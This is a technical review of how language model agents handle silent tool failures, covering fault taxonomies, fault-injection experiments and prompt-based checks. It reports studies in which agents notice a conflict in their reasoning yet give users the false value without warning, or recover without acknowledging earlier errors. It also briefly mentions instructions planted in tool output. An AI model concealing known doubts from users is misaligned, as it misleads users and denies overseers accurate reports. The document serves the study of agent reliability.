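# Detecting and isolating corrupted tool and sensor outputs in language model agents

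## Tool failures that give no error message

A language model agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as search engines, databases and code interpreters, and reading what they return. A tool can return a false result without reporting an error. Suppose a researcher asks an agent how many records in a catalogue of biological samples come from tumours and have also passed quality control. The agent sends the catalogue service a query with both conditions. But the documentation gives the wrong name for one condition, so the service doesn't recognise it, ignores it and counts every record that meets the other. The service returns a plausible number with the code 200, which means success in HTTP, the protocol of the web. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) base their experiments on cases like this one in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent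 API Failures*. Their test catalogue holds 400 synthetic records and returns only a count, so the agent cannot open the records to see what the service counted. They also found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs (application programming interfaces, which define the requests a service accepts from other programs).

The model accesses the catalogue only through tool calls, which are pieces of text that name a tool and give its inputs. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, runs each call and adds the result, called the return, to the text that the model reads next. In the experiments of Dip and colleagues, the model writes either one command or a final answer each turn, and after each command the harness passes back the status code and body of the response. The agent's only information about the catalogue comes from returns, so it has no separate view of the records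 to check a count against. Because the harness handles every return before the model reads it, developers can put checks there as well as in the model's instructions.

A sensor fits the same description. An agent that runs a greenhouse requests the temperature and reads the same text whether the number came from a thermometer or a database. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of silent tool errors, counts object detectors, translation models and robot skills as tools alongside calculators and search services. In one of its examples, an object detector labels a tomato as an apple, and the program that plans the robot's next action treats the label as correct. The paper sensibly counts a wrong output as an error only when it is wrong enough to damage the task. A mistake about bread, for example, does little harm if the robot's job concerns the tomato.

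### Four kinds of failure

Tool failures differ in two ways that determine what an agent can do about them. An explicit error comes with a signal, such as a timeout or an error code, while a silent fault returns a wrong result that looks successful and well formed. Either kind can be transient, clearing when the agent repeats the call, or persistent, recurring on every call. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines these distinctions into four kinds of failure.

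| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit error** | The server replies that it is temporarily unavailable (code 503) | The server replies that the tool does not exist (code 404) |
| **Silent fault** | A shop's stock service returns a wrong count until a delayed inventory update arrives | The catalogue ignores the misnamed condition every time |

An error code often also indicates whether a fault will persist. Code 429 (too many requests) suggests waiting and trying again, whereas code 410 (permanently gone) suggests looking for another tool. A silent fault gives the agent no such hint. The remedies are much the same (retrying if the fault is transient, or trying another route or stopping and reporting the problem if it persists), but nothing prompts the agent to use them. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that agents overlook silent faults more often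 than explicit errors. If the agent happens to repeat its query to the catalogue, it gets the same wrong number and may take it as confirmation.

Papers use different names for these failures. Zhu and colleagues call them implicit failures, and Kraishan calls them quiet failures. Fault-tolerant computing, the branch of computer engineering that studies how to keep systems working when their parts fail, has an older term, "unsignaled failure". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines it as a loss of correct service without a warning signal. The word "silent" can confuse readers of both literatures, because in that taxonomy a silent failure is one in which the system delivers no output at all, which is nearly the opposite of a tool returning bad output without an error message.

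### The forms a silent fault takes

The simplest failure of this kind is a wrong value. Kraishan produced such faults by changing a number in a tool's output by 20 to 60 percent. One fault in Dip and colleagues' catalogue imitates a bug in which a service reports the number of results on one page as the total, so the count never exceeds five.

In other cases, the tool mislabels correct data. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from e-commerce workflows, describes a user who mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The profile tool used to return "local sports" for this user, but after an update that gives one word too much weight, it returns "blockchain". The user's viewing history has not changed, and the new label would be correct for a different user.

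Stale data are hard to detect by reading because they were once correct, and last month's price looks just like today's. Zhang and colleagues include staleness in their classification of errors but left it out of the benchmark, because recognising it requires earlier or dated evidence that the agent does not have. A tool's output can also be incomplete even when every line is correct. Kraishan removed single items from lists, and a real service may omit rows when part of its database does not respond in time.

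Commercial services can also ignore a search condition, as the catalogue did. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four versions of a query to one people-search service, looking for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. When they wrote the size range with a comma, as the service expects, they got 28,417 results. With a hyphen instead, they got 160,884, the same number that the service returns with no size condition. Writing "vice_president" instead of the service's term, "vp", produced no results. All four calls returned the success code 200. Li and colleagues consider the inflated count more dangerous than the zero, because an empty result at least looks suspicious to a careful reader.

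Many silent failures occur because an API's publisher states which values a parameter accepts only in the prose of the documentation, where no program enforces the rule. If the publisher declares the rule in machine-readable form, a validator can reject any other value with an error. Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered values to services from 27 vendors. Excluding altered values that a service interpreted correctly, rules in machine-readable form led to an explicit error in all 111 cases, while rules stated only in prose led to a silent failure in 44 of 61. In 2,501 public API descriptions, they found a machine-checkable rule on only 15.2% of parameters. The test calls all went through one intermediary, run by a company with which the researchers are affiliated, and its validator raised 110 of the 111 explicit errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a validator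 can do than of how carefully the vendors themselves check their inputs. Tools can also fail silently because they change over time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a tool that worked when developers built the agent may behave differently after an update to its data or code.

Some wrong answers come from errors in the model's request to the tool. When Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" cars in all 23 attempts, because the documentation mentioned only "used" and "new". Li and colleagues count this as a silent failure too, but comparing the result with the request cannot reveal it, because the service answered the request it received and that request left out part of what the user meant.

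The forms also differ in whether the return itself contains evidence of the fault. A model that reads carefully can spot a negative stock count or a return that contradicts itself, and Zhu and colleagues include corruptions of this sort in their tests. Careful reading cannot reveal the catalogue's wrong count, because it is a plausible whole number and consistent with the rest of the response. Dip and colleagues stress that finding such a fault takes further queries.

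All these faults are accidents or side effects of design. Avižienis and colleagues separate them from malicious faults, which are introduced to do harm. By their definition, a deliberate choice can still be nonmalicious, such as a designer's decision to let a service ignore unknown parameters for its callers' convenience. Purpose matters for detection because accidental faults aren't designed to evade checks. Dip and colleagues describe a "consistent lie", in which the service falsifies all its counts so that they agree, and their count check cannot detect it. Instructions planted in a tool's output to steer the agent are a different problem from false data, and *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, lists the two as separate faults.

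### Detection, isolation, response and recovery

Handling a fault involves four tasks. Detection establishes that something is wrong, and isolation identifies which source is wrong. Response is what the harness does with the suspect value in the meantime: it may attach a warning to the value or withhold it from the model or the user. Recovery gets the task back on course. Suppose the agent has combined the catalogue's count with figures from two other services and the total looks impossible. Noticing this is detection. Tracing the problem to the catalogue is isolation, withholding the total is a response, and finding the correct name for the misnamed condition and asking again is recovery. Sun and colleagues divide the work in a similar way and study only detection, reasoning that the later steps depend on it.

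Two engineering traditions developed these ideas. One is control engineering, which designs automatic controls for machines such as aircraft and chemical plants. Control engineers began using mathematical models of machines to detect faults in the early 1970s, and *Diagnostic et commande à tolérance de fautes 1* (2019), a French volume, gives Beard's work of 1971 and Jones's of 1973 as early examples. Aerospace and the process industries took up the methods, and by 1991 the field had its own international symposium. Isermann and Ballé published the field's standard definitions in 1997, and these appear in *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC).

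The other tradition, fault-tolerant computing, has older origins. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, traces the idea to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner wrote that the surest check on a computation is to have separate and independent computers repeat it, preferably by different methods. The first electronic computers, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, had such unreliable parts that engineers duplicated them and compared the results, or triplicated them and took a vote. In 1967 Avižienis combined this masking of errors with detection, diagnosis and recovery in the concept of a fault-tolerant system, and a professional committee for the field followed in 1970. Researchers began extending the methods from accidents to attacks in the mid-1980s.

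In control engineering, IFAC uses "isolation" to mean determining the kind and location of a fault, but Avižienis, Laprie and Randell call that step "diagnosis" and use "isolation" to mean taking the faulty part out of service. An agent with several tools needs to locate the fault first, since it must know which source to distrust before it can exclude one.

Many of the terms used for checking readings also come from control engineering. Suppose a water tank has a gauge for its level and flow meters on its inlet and outlet pipes. An engineer can calculate the expected level from the two flows. The difference between the expected level and the gauge's reading is called a residual, and it stays near zero while everything works and grows when something fails. Checking a reading against its known relation to other quantities, instead of against a duplicate sensor, is called analytical redundancy.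 An engineer can detect a fault from a large residual but can't isolate it, because a leak in the tank or a bad flow meter would produce one just as a broken gauge would.

An invariant is a property that every correct return must have. A warehouse can't hold fewer than zero items, so a negative stock count is wrong whatever its cause. A false alarm occurs when a check flags a correct return as faulty. An agent that distrusted every empty search result would catch the zero for "vice_president", but it would also raise a false alarm whenever a search really had no matches. Avižienis and colleagues treat false alarms and missed failures as the two ways a checking mechanism can fail.

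### How an agent differs from a controller

These methods cannot be applied to agents unchanged. The engineer knows the equation that the tank obeys, but an agent usually has no equation for its world. Its expectations come from what the model learned in training and what it has read during the task. These are sometimes enough to spot a wrong output. Sun and colleagues give the example of a person who multiplies 120 by 131 on a calculator and expects something around ten thousand that ends in zero. A language model can form a similar expectation, but it cannot form one about the number of tumour samples in a synthetic catalogue, because the records are not in its training data.

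Most of what an agent reads is also text, and subtraction does not work on text. A gauge that is three centimetres off gives a residual of three centimetres, but no comparable figure exists for the gap between "local sports" and "blockchain", and both pass any format check. Numbers are similarly hard to check when their meaning depends on the words around them. The figure of 160,884 search results may be an accurate count of vice presidents at companies of every size, but it is the wrong answer to the question about companies with 51 to 200 employees.

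However, an agent can stop and look for more evidence, while a classical controller has a fixed set of sensors and must act on schedule. The agent can repeat an earlier call or check another source, as Zhang and colleagues allow in their tests, or it can rerun the people search without the size condition and notice that the total stays the same. Extra calls take time and money, though, and an agent makes them only if it has some reason to doubt the result.

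## What agents do with wrong results

Researchers study silent faults mainly by fault injection, in which they give an agent a task, replace a correct output with a false one, and record what the agent does next. Sun and colleagues did this in 2024 with a broken calculator and a robot-planning task, asking models to accept or reject a tool's output. According to Kraishan's review of that work, the models often accepted wrong outputs that came without an error signal. An agent in the middle of a task isn't asked to judge each output, so it has to notice errors unprompted, and the 2026 experiments test whether it does.

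### How often a false value reaches the answer

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools: web search, a code executor and a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the work and reports back). For each tool, they took a correct output and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

The search task had 418 factual questions. For each one, the researchers chose a wrong answer in advance, and another language model rewrote the search results to support it. In the main version of the test, the wrong answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. For the question of who the German chancellor is, for example, the results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The sub-agent summarised papers and novels, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary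 with a false one. The false summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, describes it as using convolution instead of attention. The code executor task had 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

Yang and colleagues report two measures. The adoption rate is how often a corrupted value that reached the agent appears in its final answer. A high rate isn't always a sign of bad judgement, since tools exist to supply information that models lack. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts, so it is a better measure of judgement. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

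| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

More than half the time, false search results displaced correct answers that the models could give unaided. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading the altered results, several named Albert II, a monkey that had flown into space earlier without reaching orbit.

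The averages hide large differences between models, especially in arithmetic. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the false outputs and Gemini 3.7 Flash 8.3%. The four GPT models adopted between 48.8% and 60.4%, although they solve roughly nine in ten of these problems on their own. Resistance with one tool did not carry over to the others. Muse Glimmer, which adopted the fewest false outputs in arithmetic, adopted 67.7% of the false search answers.

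Agents reject many values that make no sense, but not all. In a second version of the search test, the false answer came from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, and adoption fell to 12.6%. Agents still accepted invented names and absurd numbers or dates in 36.9% of cases. When the code executor's output was wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101, agents adopted it 24.5% of the time.

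Larger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates between 48.9% and 59.3% and override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. The samples are too small to rank the models (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%). The rates also cover only the questions on which the planted answer reached the agent, which was all of them for Grok 4.6 but 60% for Sonnet 5. Multiplying each model's adoption rate by the share of questions on which the planted answer reached it shows that about 49% of all 90 questions ended in the planted answer for Grok 4.6 and about 36% for Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5 has the higher adoption rate.

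Errors do more damage when an agent combines tools. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a literary fact, find the matching value in a table and use it in a calculation. The models got more than 98% of these tasks right when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned false results, accuracy fell to 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from web search.

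The study's highest rates, which are also the hardest to interpret, come from a test in which agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read. When the sub-agent's report contained one false sentence favouring a wrong option, agents chose that option 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%. An agent that hasn't seen the document has little basis for its own answer. Without the report, the models scored 40.3%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so some of the answers counted as "correct without the tool" were probably lucky guesses. With a correct report they scored 99.2%, so trusting the report is sensible here, but it leaves the agent with no protection when the report is wrong.

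Arithmetic is different, because the models can check the result themselves. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false outputs in three ways. The models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from a code executor, 1.8% when the user supplied them and 3.8% when they appeared under a heading that marked them as context. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the conditions also differed in whether the agent had a tool, and the prompt in the main arithmetic test instructed agents to use the executor. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by an inability to do the sums. The models adopted false search results at similar rates in all three conditions, between 75.4% and 82.7%.

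### Doubts that do not reach the user

Many agents reacted to the false outputs before adopting them. With the code executor, nearly every model made more calls when the outputs were false than when they were correct. Repeating a calculation could not help, because the harness multiplied the result by the same factor every time. An agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew. For example, a program that printed 1 would have returned the factor.

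Some reasoning models also noted conflicts in the intermediate text they produce before answering. Yang and colleagues examined the last part of this text in runs that ended with a false answer. In the arithmetic runs, two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time. Those figures include remarks about rounding and formatting, but in 73.0% and 64.2% of the runs the models stated the correct value and then gave the user the false one. The smaller model never warned the user in these runs, and the larger one did so in 6.9% of them. The GPT models mentioned conflicts far less often, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, so the two sets of results can't be reliably compared.

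Across the search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted falsehood also contained a warning. Muse Glimmer produced about two-thirds of those warnings, and the rate without it is 1.5%. The absence of a warning is therefore almost no evidence, to someone who sees only the final answer, that the agent believed the tool's output.

### Explicit errors and silent faults compared

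Yang and colleagues tested only returns that looked successful, whereas Kraishan compared such returns with explicit errors in the same tasks. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel services and similar environments. Each trial had at most one fault, after which the tools worked normally. The fault was a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a well-formed but wrong return, and only the last came without an error message. The analysis covers 1,694 of the 1,920 trials. In the rest, the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

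To measure detection, Kraishan had a language model read each agent's next message and classify whether the agent had treated the returned output as a problem. Kraishan did not tell the model whether the trial contained a fault. Agents detected 91.3% of explicit errors and 58.8% of silent faults. Detection rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within one percentage point of each other, although the errors call for quite different responses. This suggests that the error message itself raised detection. Timeouts and silent faults also occurred at the same typical point in the task, so timing doesn't explain the gap between them.

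Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. They would presumably have reported a problem in some of the faulty trials even without the fault, so 58.8% overstates how well they detect silent faults. If they are equally prone to false alarms in both kinds of trial, silent faults led to a report in only about 44% of the trials in which the agent would otherwise have reported nothing. The same correction gives about 88% for explicit errors.

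Overall, agents recovered about as often when they detected a fault (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%). For a given kind of fault, detection was associated with better recovery, but part of that association reflects differences between models. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the files, orders or bookings ended up exactly as they had in a separate fault-free run by the same model. Because models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate after a silent fault was 60.4%, which is within ordinary variation, and only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. Kraishan notes that a trial with a silent fault can count as recovered even if the agent passes a wrong value on to the user, because reading and reporting a value doesn't change the environment.

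Each of Kraishan's three model families included a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not differ measurably. The detection gap was clearest in the Qwen pair. Three pairs are too few to establish what effect reasoning has in general, and all the models are old by late 2026.

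Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents can work around a fault. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four kinds of failure described earlier. An agent succeeds if it applies the right remedy (a retry, an equivalent tool or a justified stop). The table shows how often four of the nine models succeeded under the standard prompt, which does not mention faults.

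| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, persistent | Silent, transient | Silent, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 49.00% | 27.00% | 5.75% | 6.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.00% | 6.75% | 9.00% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.50% | 36.50% | 22.75% | 9.50% | 7.25% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.00% | 42.25% | 18.75% | 3.25% | 2.25% |

A retry works in both transient columns, but agents succeed far less often when no error message appears. The silent faults were not especially subtle. They included self-contradictory returns, physically impossible values, missing fields and irrelevant responses.

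The standard prompt probably made agents more likely to accept wrong results, because it required every fact to come from a tool call and forbade them to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge. A prompt that warned of possible faults raised the overall scores of all nine models, but they still did much worse than without faults. Among the six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in fault-free success but only 4.88 points in recovery from faults of all kinds.

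Silent faults account for only part of the large drop in task success that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *PlanBench-XL*. Their benchmark sets 327 retail tasks, for which the agent must search among 1,665 tools and chain several together. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks under normal conditions and 11.36% under the harshest, in which the researchers blocked every route to the solution except the longest. In their ordinary test with a single open route, it solved around 30%. Much of the drop therefore reflects the loss of alternatives and the difficulty of following a long route.

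The blocked tools also failed in different ways: some returned an error message, some silently returned a wrong value, and some were only similar to the tool the agent needed. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues kept the blocked tools the same and changed only how their replacements behaved. Silent failures produced the lowest accuracy in every model they compared. Silent failures are therefore especially harmful, but the comparison doesn't show how much of GPT-5.4's 40-point fall they caused.

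The study also found that agents used the false value as input to a later call after 42.2% of silent failures, and GPT-5.4 did so after 55.9%. They never used an error message this way. Even a value of an obviously wrong kind can come back in an ordinary format, such as the benchmark's refund status of "tuna".

The models also failed in different ways. When some tools were blocked, GPT-5.4 openly gave up in 80.6% of its failures, although the prompt stated that every task had a solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong answer in 65.9% of its failures. The accuracy score counts both as zero, but when a model openly gives up, the user can see that the task is unfinished.

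A tool can also mislead an agent through its description. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered one source of information per task: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool definitions. Ten models lost an average of 21.8% of their original score on one set of professional tasks and 26.4% on another. The edits to tools changed their descriptions, their permitted options or the list of available tools, but not the values they returned. These results are therefore closer to the wrong name in the sample catalogue's documentation than to its wrong count. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. Each change had only 19 trials, but the difference fits the pattern in the other experiments, since a missing tool is obvious and a false description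 raises no error.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all on tasks it had solved in their original form. In 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 the first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. They read only failures, and only those of the model that lost the most on the first set of tasks, so these counts don't show how often agents in general raise doubts. Some newer models lost much less. On that first set of tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% of its score, compared with 46.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

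### Recovery when later evidence is correct

Agents did much better in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026). The experiment began with successful runs on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. Across 3,175 such runs with three models, the agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of those the researchers judged. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 71% to 78% of the time.

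This is good evidence that one false return need not ruin a task. But the conditions were favourable, because the model had already answered every question correctly with the same tools, and everything it read after the false return was genuine. Agents seldom explained what had happened, and in 54.8% of runs they reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually did not notice when it was fluent but false.

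For a trivia question, silent recovery is nearly as good as explicit recovery. It is worse for an agent that takes actions before it finishes, because a correct final answer doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent based on a false result. And if the agent never identifies the bad result, neither the user nor the operator learns that a tool needs attention.

### Why the rates differ

An adoption rate of 68.0% and a recovery rate of 87.5% may look contradictory, but the experiments put agents in different positions.

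| Experiment | What later calls return | Could the model know the right value? | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The same falsehood | Often; the override rate covers these cases | The final answer |
| Kraishan | Correct results | Sometimes, from earlier steps in the task | The agent's next message and the final state of the environment |
| Zhu and colleagues | Correct results on a retry or from another tool, depending on the fault | Sometimes, but the prompt forbids substituting it | Completion of the task, or a justified stop |
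| Liu and colleagues | Correct results from tools on an open route | No, because the values are invented | The final answer |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | Correct results | Perhaps; it had already answered with the tools | The final answer, and whether the agent acknowledged the error |

Whether agents could find correct evidence probably explains most of the contrast. Yang and colleagues removed the right answer from every altered search result, including the web addresses, so an agent that searched again found more support for the falsehood. In the HotpotQA experiment, a further search turned up the truth. But the agent also has to retrieve the correct evidence. In ToolMaze, it could do so by repeating the call when the fault was transient, yet the four models in the earlier table still succeeded less than 10% of the time. A HotpotQA agent goes on searching anyway and may find the truth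 by accident, whereas a ToolMaze agent has to repeat a call that seems to have worked.

Models also adopt wrong results less often when they are likely to know the answer already. Adoption in Yang and colleagues' search test was 59.7% for facts that never change and 76.6% for facts that change quickly. With the sub-agent, it was 24.0% for well-known older papers and 55.4% for papers published after the models' training. The same pattern appears in arithmetic, where Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted none of the false sums but 32.0% of the false powers, which are harder to estimate. Knowledge gives little protection in web search, however, where the override rate stayed above 50% even for facts that never change.

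Finally, detection rates depend on what counts as detection. Kraishan's judge scored only what an agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it. Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen models show how common this can be. Unmentioned detection may also help explain why the two studies appear to conflict. Kraishan found that reasoning models detect fewer faults, but Yang and colleagues found that Qwen models adopt fewer falsehoods when they reason first. For the larger Qwen model, adoption of false code outputs fell from 37.9% to 19.2%. Reasoning may make a model better at handling a fault but less likely to mention it. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different tasks and faults.

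### What injected faults can show about real ones

With fault injection, researchers know the right answer in every trial and can change one thing at a time. They measure how an agent behaves once a fault has reached it. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how often tools fail in ordinary use, which these experiments don't measure.

How often agents adopt a wrong result depends heavily on the kind of fault. In Yang and colleagues' search test, the same models answering the same questions adopted a planted false answer 12.6%, 36.9% or 68.0% of the time, depending only on its type. An operator would have to know which kinds of fault its own tools produce before using any of these figures as a forecast. The researchers designed the faults themselves rather than drawing them from records of real failures.

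These tests probably underestimate how often agents go wrong in some settings and overestimate it in others. Many of the injected faults are cruder than real ones. A careful reader can reject "tuna" as a refund status, but the 160,884 results from the people-search service looked reasonable. Agents that miss crude faults would presumably miss more of the subtle kind. However, a real web search usually turns up at least some pages with the right answer, so Yang and colleagues' results may exaggerate how often agents go wrong on the open web. Their test is a better model of a tool that gives a single account, such as a company database or a search service that returns one written summary. The arithmetic test measures how far models defer to a computer, but it doesn't represent a common fault, because code executors do not normally multiply their output by a constant. Wrong results from code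 are more likely to come from mistakes in the program, which the model usually wrote itself.

Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than absolute rates. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts and silent faults occurred at the same typical step of the same tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the two kinds of transient fault had the same remedy. Agents in both experiments did much worse when there was no error message, and this difference does not depend on whether the faults occur in realistic proportions.

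Such comparisons still need more than one fault-free run as a baseline. If Kraishan had used a single clean run and blamed every difference from it on the fault, a silent fault would have appeared to spoil about 40% of trials, but repeated clean runs differed from each other almost as often.

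## Making the model itself more sceptical

The engineer with the water tank compares the gauge with a level calculated from the two flows. A language model can similarly compare a tool's output with a prediction based on what it learned in training. If it predicts a sum of about 130 and the code executor returns 180, the gap works like a residual, and a large gap is a reason to doubt the output. Developers can try to make the model act on such gaps by instructing it, labelling the results it reads, retraining it or altering its internal computations.

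This approach is limited because agents call tools mostly when their own knowledge is weak. An agent summarising a paper that came out last month has no expectation to compare the summary with. An agent's expectations may also be out of date. A model trained while Olaf Scholz was chancellor won't expect his successor's name, and if it distrusts every unexpected result, it will reject the right answer. Any attempt to make a model more sceptical therefore has to be judged by how many correct results the model rejects as well as how many false ones it catches.

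*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models of that period weighed their own knowledge against a supplied passage by putting passages with wrong answers in their prompts. The models followed a wrong passage less often when they had been confident of their own answer, or when the passage was further from the truth. The arithmetic results of Yang and colleagues fit both patterns. Agents adopted 56.3% of false outputs that kept the sign of the correct answer but only 14.7% of those that reversed it. Products are harder to estimate than sums, and among outputs with the right sign, agents adopted 64.4% of false products but only 20.5% of false sums.

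### Instructions to check

The easiest intervention is to add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's request. Yang and colleagues tested three additions on six of their models. "Compare" requires the agent to find the claim its answer depends on, compare the tool's result with its prior knowledge and the task's constraints, and base the answer on that comparison. "Verify" applies only when the agent sees a conflict, and requires it to make one substantially different check for independent counterevidence instead of repeating the call. "Disclose" requires the agent to give the user the competing claims and the basis for each, and to say which one it used.

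The table shows average accuracy when the tool returned correct results and average adoption when it returned false ones.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
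| Code: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

Yang and colleagues recommend Verify as a starting point because it lowers adoption with all three tools without a measurable loss of accuracy. This recommendation is reasonable, but agents given the instruction still adopted 70.0% of the false search answers. The reductions for search are also smaller than they appear in the table, because the instructions changed which questions count towards the adoption rate. On matched questions, Compare lowered adoption by 5.3 percentage points and Verify by 4.0.

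Almost all of the accuracy lost to Compare in search came from one model. With correct results, Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the average for the other five models barely changed. With false results, the planted answer reached Qwen3-30B on 204 of the 418 questions, down from about 378 per run without the instruction. Told to consult its own knowledge, the model had probably stopped searching on many questions and answered from memory, which gives it the right answer only 42.3% of the time.

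The instructions helped most when agents least needed the tool. Compare lowered adoption of false search answers by 12.6 points for facts that never change, but by only 4.3 points for facts that change quickly. With the sub-agent, agents adopted about 58% of the false claims for papers published after the models' training, with or without Verify. Which instruction works better also depends on the model, even within one family. With the code executor, Compare cut GPT-5.4-mini's adoption from 48.8% to 23.7%, while Verify cut it only to 41.3%. For the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, Verify worked much better than Compare.

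The experiment probably understates how much Verify could help elsewhere. Follow-up calls returned the same falsehood, so any improvement had to come from the model's own knowledge or reasoning. An agent would have more to gain from seeking a second source if an uncorrupted one were available.

Zhu and colleagues obtained much larger gains for some models with the failure-aware prompt in their ToolMaze benchmark. The prompt warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and tells the agent to consider whether the fields are present, the values reasonable and the types suitable for the next step. It adds that different combinations of tools may accomplish the same task, and that the agent should stop and report the failure if none works. On transient silent faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. MiniMax M2.7 did not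 improve (9.50% before and 9.25% after).

Part of this gain has little to do with scepticism. The same prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's success after transient explicit errors from 49.00% to 75.50%, though the agent doesn't need to be sceptical to notice an error message. It apparently benefited from being told how to carry on. Operators can't predict when a tool will fail, so they would have to leave the prompt on all the time, and it is unclear whether that harms performance when tool results are correct. Zhu and colleagues describe using the failure-aware prompt only in runs with faults, so the small differences between their fault-free scores may be ordinary variation between runs.

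Kraishan gave the agent a much shorter instruction to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. This had no measurable effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, with or without reasoning. Detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%, and false alarms did not change.

Kraishan points out that a short disclaimer helped the models Sun and colleagues tested, and suggests that judging one output on request is easier than noticing a fault while carrying out a plan. But Zhu and colleagues' agents were also carrying out a task, so this can't be the whole explanation.

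The faults themselves probably matter more. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to generate theirs, and told it to make faults that common sense could catch without any outside check, such as a price of minus $50 or a record last updated before it was created. Kraishan's altered numbers and shortened lists were more plausible, and an agent often doesn't know precisely enough what to expect to notice them. The longer prompt also describes what a bad result looks like and what to do about it, while Kraishan's line leaves both to the agent. The studies used different models and measured different outcomes, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed. I still expect that a general instruction to be careful does little to help an agent catch a plausible wrong number.

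### Labels on the results

A provider can tell the model how much to trust a source, instead of relying on the model's judgement of the content. Yang and colleagues attached a label to each false search result and told the agent to consider the label. Some labels named a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X). Others rated reliability, either with a score of 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95 or as "high" or "low".

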